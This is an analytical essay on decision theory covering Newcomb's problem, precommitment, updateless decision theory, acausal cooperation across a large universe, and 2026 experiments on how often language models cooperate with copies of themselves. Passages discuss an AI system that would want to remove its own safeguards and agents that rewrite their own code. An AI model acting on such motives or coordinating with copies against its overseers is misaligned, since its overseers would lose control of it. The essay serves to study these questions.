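On Eells's graph, a player who knows her own decision learns nothing about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. On Spohn's graph, the decision is the common cause of the act and the prediction that Reichenbach's principle requires. Deciding to take one box is therefore worth far more than deciding to take both if the predictor is reliable, and this comparison uses only ordinary causal arrows that run forwards in time.

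Spohn also considers removing the decision variable from a graph like this, which leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it reflects a common cause, not backward causation. If the arrow followed the order of time, it would run from the prediction to the act, and Pearl's operation would delete it. Spohn reverses it because otherwise the act would stay linked to the decision's later effects but not to its earlier ones, although the timing makes no difference to the causal structure.

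He denies that this makes him an evidential decision theorist. He still advises the woman who fears she has the smoking gene to smoke, since her decision does not cause the gene. He thinks she should abstain only if the desire to smoke itself damages the lungs.

Newcomb's problem is harder because, while the scientist asks for an early decision, a player usually hears about the boxes after the predictor has made the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberation only reveals this to her. Similarly, most people have never asked themselves whether polar bears live in Africa, but their answer was settled before anyone raised the question. Spohn concedes that this suggestion "may be the weak part" of his account.

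Spohn's argument does look weak in Newcomb's problem. If the player is discovering an old commitment, she is not choosing it now, and a two-boxer will say that she is only receiving good news. If she is making up her mind now, she is too late to influence the prediction. Spohn's graph fits only if the earlier disposition and the present deliberation count as one decision, which is close to FDT's claim that the prediction and the choice reflect one function. His theory is straightforwardly causal in the toxin puzzle, but in Newcomb's problem it is causal only for someone who accepts that the disposition and the deliberation are one decision.

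The same reasoning applies to the software twins. If the original program was already committed to sending before the authorities copied it, that commitment is a cause of both twins' choices, and Spohn's approach favours sending. But suppose two engineering teams that had never been in contact happened to write programs that compute the same function. Those programs have no earlier decision in common, so Spohn's graph contains no arrow from either program's decision to the other's choice, and his approach misses the correlation, which comes only from their shared computation.

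### Links between matching computations

One online proposal adds the missing link directly. It calls two agents *entangled* over a decision if they would make the same choice whenever they had the same beliefs. Its proof, written with the help of proof-checking software, shows that this relation sorts the decisions in a causal graph into separate groups. An agent chooses for her whole group, evaluating each option by adding up the ordinary causal effects of every member's act. A player and the predictor's simulation of her belong to one group, so she compares a world in which both take one box with a world in which both take two. Similarly, the software twins compare both sending with both taking.

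To find out who is in her group, the agent looks for a proof, from the text of the two programs, that they would always agree. She doesn't run the other program, because if each program simulated the other, neither would ever finish. If she finds no proof, she treats the other agent as independent and takes the $1,000. This method will miss many real matches. Two programs that calculate pi by different formulas have very different texts, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can tell whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. The hope was that later versions would assign probabilities to entanglement. The proposal also had no procedure for putting the computations into the graph, a gap it shares with FDT.

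Commenters discussed some simpler fixes. One suggested letting information about the agent's choice travel along the double-headed arrows that statisticians already use to mark hidden common causes. But the smoking gene would put such an arrow between smoking and cancer, and an agent who followed it would give up smoking for no causal benefit. Another commenter would draw an ordinary arrow from the choice to the prediction. CDT then recommends taking one box without any change to its formula, because the formula takes the graph as given. However, physically forcing the player to take both boxes wouldn't change yesterday's prediction, so the arrow fails the usual test for causal influence. Two predictors who tried to predict each other would also create a loop, which causal graphs of this kind don't allow.

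The entanglement links also fail that test, since a fault in one machine doesn't change the other. An agent who chooses for the whole group doesn't hold her copy's choice fixed, which Lewis and Schwarz think she should do. The proposal keeps CDT's way of tracing effects, but it is FDT in most other respects.

### Binding oneself in advance

CDT recommends binding oneself to take one box if one can do so before the prediction. Yudkowsky uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to argue that this matters outside thought experiments. A selfish man whose car has broken down in the desert promises to reward a passing driver for taking him home. In Yudkowsky's figures, the rescue would cost the driver $20 and the reward would be $100. The man knows that he won't pay, because paying would bring him no further benefit once he is home. He can't lie convincingly, so the driver can tell and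 leaves him there. If he could bind himself to pay, he would get home. The driver wants to come out ahead, not to reward irrationality, and she doesn't have to be a superhuman predictor.

Yudkowsky calls an agent *reflectively inconsistent* if she would prefer to have a different decision rule. He accepts that reflective inconsistency is not always a defect. If someone threatens to kill a woman's daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences, she should rewrite her rule if she can, but that is no argument against thinking about consequences. He considers Newcomb's problem different because, as he and Soares later argued, it is fair.

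James Joyce replies on the two-boxer's behalf that when she wishes she were the one-boxing type, she is wishing for the one-boxer's options, which doesn't commit her to approving of the one-boxer's choice. Binding herself on Monday and choosing on Friday are also different acts with different effects, so she can consistently favour resolving to one-box and, later, taking the extra $1,000. This seems a fair defence of CDT as an account of single choices. But a CDT machine that expected to meet predictors and could edit its own code would soon stop following CDT.

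Yudkowsky expected such an agent to turn itself into one that always acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a more limited successor, which takes one box only if the predictor examined it after the original agent had written its code. Suppose the rewriting happens at 7:00 and the predictor never makes mistakes:

| Agent's rule | Predictor examines it at 6:59 | Predictor examines it at 7:01 |
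|---|---|---|
| CDT, with no rewriting | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| The successor that CDT writes | Both boxes, $1,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| FDT | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |

Nothing the agent writes at 7:00 can affect a prediction made at 6:59. According to CDT, an exception for predictions made before the rewriting is therefore worth an extra $1,000 in every such game. But a predictor that examined the agent at 6:59 could foresee the rewriting and the exception, and would leave the box empty. Arbital remarks that the moment of the successor's creation has "magical significance" to it.

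If the software program can bind itself before the authorities copy it, both twins will inherit the resolution, so CDT recommends resolving to send. Once the copy exists, a program that rewrites itself leaves its twin unchanged, so according to CDT it gains nothing by doing so. Programs written by separate teams never had an earlier moment when one resolution could have bound them both. Precommitment works entirely causally, so it helps only with matches that the commitment itself causes.

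### Paying not to know

The order of events can be uncertain too. Yudkowsky discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the predictor sometimes fills the box or leaves it empty only after the player has chosen. In Bostrom's version this happens about half the time, but 10% is enough to cause trouble for CDT.

Suppose a player doesn't know whether the predictor has already moved, and there is a 10% chance that taking one box will cause the million to appear. That chance is worth $100,000 to her, and taking one box costs only $1,000, so CDT recommends one box. An infallible predictor that moves first will foresee this and fill the box, so she wins $1,000,000 whether the predictor moves before or after her.

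Now suppose she will learn the order before she chooses. In nine games out of ten she will learn that the predictor has already moved, take both boxes, and find the closed one empty. Her average winnings fall to

.9 × $1,000 + .1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

If someone asks her before the game begins, she should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to be sure of staying ignorant. But once the predictor may already have moved, CDT recommends paying up to $900 for the information. In 90% of cases the contents of the box are already fixed, and knowing this would let her take another $1,000. If the predictor expected her to buy the information, it would leave the box empty whenever it moved first.

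Free information can't normally harm an agent who uses it well. Yudkowsky says that a causal decision theorist never has a reason to avoid it in problems where the outcome depends only on what she actually does. Here the outcome also depends on what the predictor expects her to do, so she can have a reason to avoid information. She can explain this, since refusing information is another way of binding herself. But she then needs a new commitment for each piece of information that might change her mind.

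### Agents that endorse their own rule

An agent who never wanted to change her rule would not need such commitments. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no motive to change them over time. They are interested in tiling partly because a safeguard in an AI system is of little use if the system would rather remove it. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem, but they sketch proofs that updateless decision theory (UDT) can. UDT, which Wei Dai proposed, recommends the act that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation she would face.

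In one version of UDT, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation. The proof is short:

1. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting.
2. Assume that the world is fair, in the sense that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour.
3. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite herself.

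Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent who makes every choice in one calculation never has to trust a later self. A more realistic agent makes each choice when she needs to, but she may fail to coordinate with herself. In their example, an agent must press a red or green button on two occasions, and she forgets the first press before the second. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If she is more than two-thirds confident that she presses red on the other occasion, pressing red now has the higher expected payoff, so she may end up with $5 instead of $10.

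One of their theorems assumes that such traps don't arise. Another lets the agent be ignorant of what her later selves will do, but it still needs the strong assumptions that each act of rewriting can change only one response and that she already knows how good her later choice will be. They compare this foreknowledge to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it.

UDT is harder to apply under logical uncertainty. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100 to anyone who would have handed over the $10. A policy of paying gains $45 on average, so UDT recommends paying even after the agent has seen heads. If the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent who has calculated the digit would have to act on the beliefs she held before calculating it. But a logical inductor's early beliefs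 can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues doubt that an agent should honour commitments based on them. They want her to use what she has calculated unless she has a good reason not to, but they do not yet have a theorem for such an agent.

UDT conditions on the agent's policy, and Demski and colleagues deliberately leave causal notions out. But their three-step proof works for any rule, causal or not, that ranks whole policies only by outward behaviour. The updateless version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe could therefore pass the same test. That theory can still recommend that the twin prisoners confess, so an agent could be fully content with her decision rule and still ignore her copy.

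## Acting on correlation with agents one never meets

An agent who ignores her correlation with her copy misses one good bargain. If logical correlation is a reason to act, much more is at stake, because agents other than her copies may also reason as she does. *Acausal reasoning* means choosing partly for the sake of events that one's act is correlated with but does not cause. In a large enough universe, those events could include the choices of an enormous number of strangers.

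Oesterheld (2017) developed this idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, arguing that we should promote the values of beings we can never contact, because doing so is evidence that they will promote ours. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published the paper, now calls the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. According to CLR's *Overview*, the proposal is not a current research priority for CLR.

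### From twenty letters to a large universe

The argument starts from a game that Oesterheld adapts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer "C" or "D" without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and answering D gives the person who answers $5. Everyone cares only about their own money. Each person gets $38 if all twenty answer C and $5 if all answer D, but anyone who answers D gets $5 more than they would by answering C, whatever the others do. The letter also tells them that all twenty think alike about such strange problems.

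Suppose that when a player answers C, her credence that each of the others does too rises by d. She then expects $38 × d more from them and gives up $5, so EDT recommends C if d is more than about .13, whereas CDT recommends D for any d.

When Hofstadter tried a version of this on friends and colleagues whom he considered rational, 14 answered D and six answered C. One of the six had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector. Clever people evidently don't all reason alike about such games, and even those who give the same answer can have different reasons for it.

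Oesterheld extends the game to the universe as follows:

1. The universe probably contains a vast number of intelligent agents whom no signal from us can reach. Several theories in physics imply this, the simplest being that space is infinite.
2. Some of these agents care about what happens in places they will never see. Someone who wants less suffering, for example, may want less of it everywhere.
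3. Agents have different values, and each can sometimes do a lot for the values of others at little cost to her own.
4. Some of them think about this situation much as we do. If we decide to help, that is evidence that they will too.
5. The help we can then expect may be worth more to us than our own help costs, in which case we should help.

Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it by 1 more unit or build a society full of art and science, which agents elsewhere would value at 100 units. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and much neglected suffering. Both get more of what they want if each works on what the other values.

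This only requires the agent's decision to be evidence about the decisions of agents who can help her. Unlike in ordinary trade, the agents she helps don't have to be able to repay her.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps and still refuse to help. Binding herself in advance doesn't change this, as Oesterheld acknowledges, because no commitment she makes today influences the distant agents.

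### A break-even calculation

Suppose helping costs an agent 1 unit of whatever she values. A million distant agents face a similar choice, and help from any one of them would be worth 0.01 units to her. If her decision to help raises her credence that each of them helps by 0.001, her expected return is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10 units

The return covers the cost as long as the increase is at least 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. CDT holds the distant agents' choices fixed, so it counts only the cost:

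| Increase in each agent's chance of helping | Expected return | Net value under EDT | Net value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | +9 | −1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1 |

The increase can be an average across the agents. If 1,000 of the million agents are certain to choose as she does and the rest are unaffected, the expected return is again 10 units.

Adding agents does not increase the return if each agent helps only one recipient. Suppose each agent picks a recipient at random from the million and gives help worth 10,000 units to that recipient. This gives the 0.01 units per agent in the calculation. Doubling the number of agents halves the chance that a given agent picks her, so the return is still 10 units. A larger universe increases the return only if one act can benefit many agents at once. That could happen when many agents share a value, since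 a reduction in suffering counts for everyone who wants less suffering.

Acting on these correlations involves multiplying a tiny number by a huge one, as in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger demands money by promising an astronomical reward that is almost certainly fictitious. Oesterheld argues that the cases are usually different. If a billion agents each become 1% more likely to help, we can be nearly certain that about ten million more of them will help. This is right if the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another and we are confident of the 1%. But suppose an agent in the smaller example thinks there is a 1% chance that her choice raises every distant agent's chance of helping by 0.1, and a 99% chance that it makes no difference. The average increase is still 0.001 and her expected return is still 10 units, but she is 99% sure that she will get nothing in return.

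Some distant agents might tend to do the *opposite* of what she does. The effect of this is limited, because two agents who both do the opposite of a third do the same as each other. Oesterheld shows that for n agents who each either help or don't, the average covariance between pairs (a measure of how far two quantities vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). If each of the million agents is as likely as not to help, this lower limit means that helping reduces the others' chances of helping by at most about one in a million on average. A typical agent would lose only 0.01 units this way. An unusual agent could lose more, but an agent would need some reason to think she is unusual.

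### Where the estimate could come from

No track record could reveal a difference as small as 0.0001. By the formula for a predictor's record, detecting it even half the time would take about 190 million agents in each of two groups, and nobody has observed even one distant agent. Like the match between the two calculators, this correlation exists in a reasoner's credences, not in frequencies. Oesterheld calls it logical and says it doesn't require a common cause of the agents' decisions.

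We therefore have to estimate it from what the agents have in common, which could be any of the following:

- **Code.** Two agents run the same program, as the software twins do. Given the same inputs, they match even in arbitrary choices.
- **Argument.** Two agents with different designs are persuaded by the same reasoning. They match in the choices that this reasoning settles, and perhaps in nothing else.
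- **Circumstance.** Two agents face the same kind of situation. People in a rainy town tend to carry umbrellas on the same days, but someone who already knows that it is raining learns nothing about her neighbours from picking up her own.

Oesterheld's proposal relies mainly on shared arguments. Close copies of us would mostly share our values, so we would gain little by trading with them. Similar circumstances only ensure that the same argument applies. Agents without a shared past can also share a short argument, since sharing it adds little to their algorithmic mutual information.

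But relying on arguments reduces the number of agents who count. Oesterheld accepts that acting for a particular reason gives us no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If someone helps because she finds the argument for acausal cooperation convincing, she learns nothing about agents who have never heard of it. He supposes for illustration that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all. In the example with a million agents, that leaves 100. Even if all 100 were certain to choose as she does, their help would be worth 1 unit, which only equals what she gives up by helping.

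Information about the others can also remove the correlation. In one of Oesterheld's variations on the letter game, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting answers tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will send D. The player's own answer then gives her almost no further evidence about the others' answers. People on Earth often know a lot about one another and usually meet again, so they have ordinary reasons to cooperate. Oesterheld therefore thinks acausal cooperation rarely matters between humans.

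### When two estimates disagree

Suppose two people must decide together whether to spend the 1 unit. One thinks that helping would raise each distant agent's chance of helping by 0.001, and the other thinks the figure is 0.00001. The first expects a net gain of 9 units and the second a net loss of 0.9. Their decision then depends on how they average their estimates. With the ordinary average, about 0.0005, they should help. With the geometric mean, which is commonly used when estimates differ by factors of ten, the figure is 0.0001 and they exactly break even.

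They can't check which estimate is right, because each estimate compares two probabilities and they can observe at most one of the two situations. One of them might think a particular distant agent has a .9 chance of helping if they help and .3 if they don't, while the other says .6 and .55. If they help and somehow learn that the distant agent helped too, this favours .9 over .6 but does not test .3 against .55. If all the agents are deterministic programs, there may be no fact about what the distant agent would have done had these two decided otherwise. The distant agent is also out of reach, so they won't learn what it did.

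One online proposal is for the two people to compare the methods behind their estimates. Each has rules of thumb for guessing the outputs of programs too complex to run. They can test these rules on questions whose answers they can check, and keep the rules that do best. In logical induction, this would mean putting the traders from both people's markets into a single market and giving it all the information that either market had received. A version that takes less computation scores each trader in its original market and combines the winners, but a trader may have done well there only because its rivals were poor.

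This would let the two people test, over many pairs of programs, how often the second program says yes when the first does, and how often it says yes when the first says no. They would still have to decide which pairs resemble themselves and an unknown civilization, which is the reference class problem again. A rule that predicts arithmetic programs well may be useless for predicting aliens. The correlation would also disappear if they calculated enough to work out what the distant agent will do. The proposal's author thinks the method would probably be hard to use in practice, and it seems more useful as an account of what the two people disagree about.

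### How often AI models match

Researchers can't observe distant civilizations, but they can run the same AI model many times and compare it with other models. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put 12 open-ended requests, such as to name any city in the world, to 301 people and 16 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. One condition offered no reward for matching, another rewarded giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and the third rewarded giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per condition. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

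| | No reward for matching | Reward for the same answer | Reward for different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two runs of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Two things can agree often without being correlated, as with the tester who always predicted "both". If a model answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Tokyo" 20% of the time, two independent runs will agree 68% of the time, but someone who knows those rates learns nothing about the second run from the first.

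A model that doesn't know its own habits is like a player who doesn't know whether she has the trait that the predictor detects. If the model cooperates, it should become more confident that another run of the same model will cooperate too.

Two runs of one model use parameters from the same training process and apply the same calculation to the same question. Different models perform different calculations, so something else must explain their 36% agreement. The obvious explanation is that they learned from much of the same text, which is an ordinary common cause.

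Shared reasoning also appears to contribute. The models answered 1 in 5.8% of cases when nothing depended on matching, and in 78.8% when matching earned a reward. Models with different designs seem to have worked out that 1 is the number another model would expect them to choose. But they may have learned to reason this way from the same texts, so the experiment shows effects of both shared origin and shared reasoning without separating them. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy changed the agreement rates by only about two percentage points.

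Agents that agree on harmless questions may still choose differently when their interests conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven companies. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% of the time, so whatever the two have in common did not lead them to the same choices.

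Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves. Each model knew its partner was a copy but couldn't communicate with it. On their scale, 0 is the worst result that two equally placed players would reach in equilibrium (mutual defection, in the prisoner's dilemma) and 1 is the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the smaller models scored between .2 and .65. When the players needed to choose different actions, several models scored below −.5 because the copies kept making the same choice.

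These copies, too, share both an origin and a computation. Every model was told about its partner, so the scores don't show how much that knowledge mattered. In games with four to six copies and three actions, most of the smaller models did worse than equilibrium play. This is discouraging for cooperation among millions, although the two strongest models did not take part in those games.

### Similarity that models are told about

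*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told, as a percentage, how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got nothing. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating by somewhere between 60% and 80%.

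This is roughly what EDT would recommend. If a model reads the percentage as the chance that its partner will make the same choice, cooperation is better above 75% when the model assumes that the partner will otherwise do the opposite, and above 50% when it assumes that the partner will otherwise defect. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and some of its written reasoning included the causal argument that it had no control over its partner.

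The models accounted much less reliably for where the percentage came from. When the prompt attributed it to a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated such scores as noise, but at 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar five of the models actually were, using tests of moral judgment, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge. The scores ranged from 62% to 99%, excluding direct comparisons of answers on the expert knowledge test. A partner of GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five, would have cooperated and received nothing if it had treated that model's high score as the chance that they would choose alike. Similar answers to test questions are therefore a poor guide to whether two agents accept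 the same argument about cooperation, which is the similarity that Oesterheld's proposal depends on.

In another experiment, which Kundu and colleagues cite, researchers told models whether their partner would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to share its reasoning, not on whether the partner was the same model. This result doesn't show how often the models' reasoning actually matches.

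To measure the effect of shared computation alone, researchers would need agents that reason alike but have no designers or training text in common. The models in these studies all learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which distant civilizations have never read.
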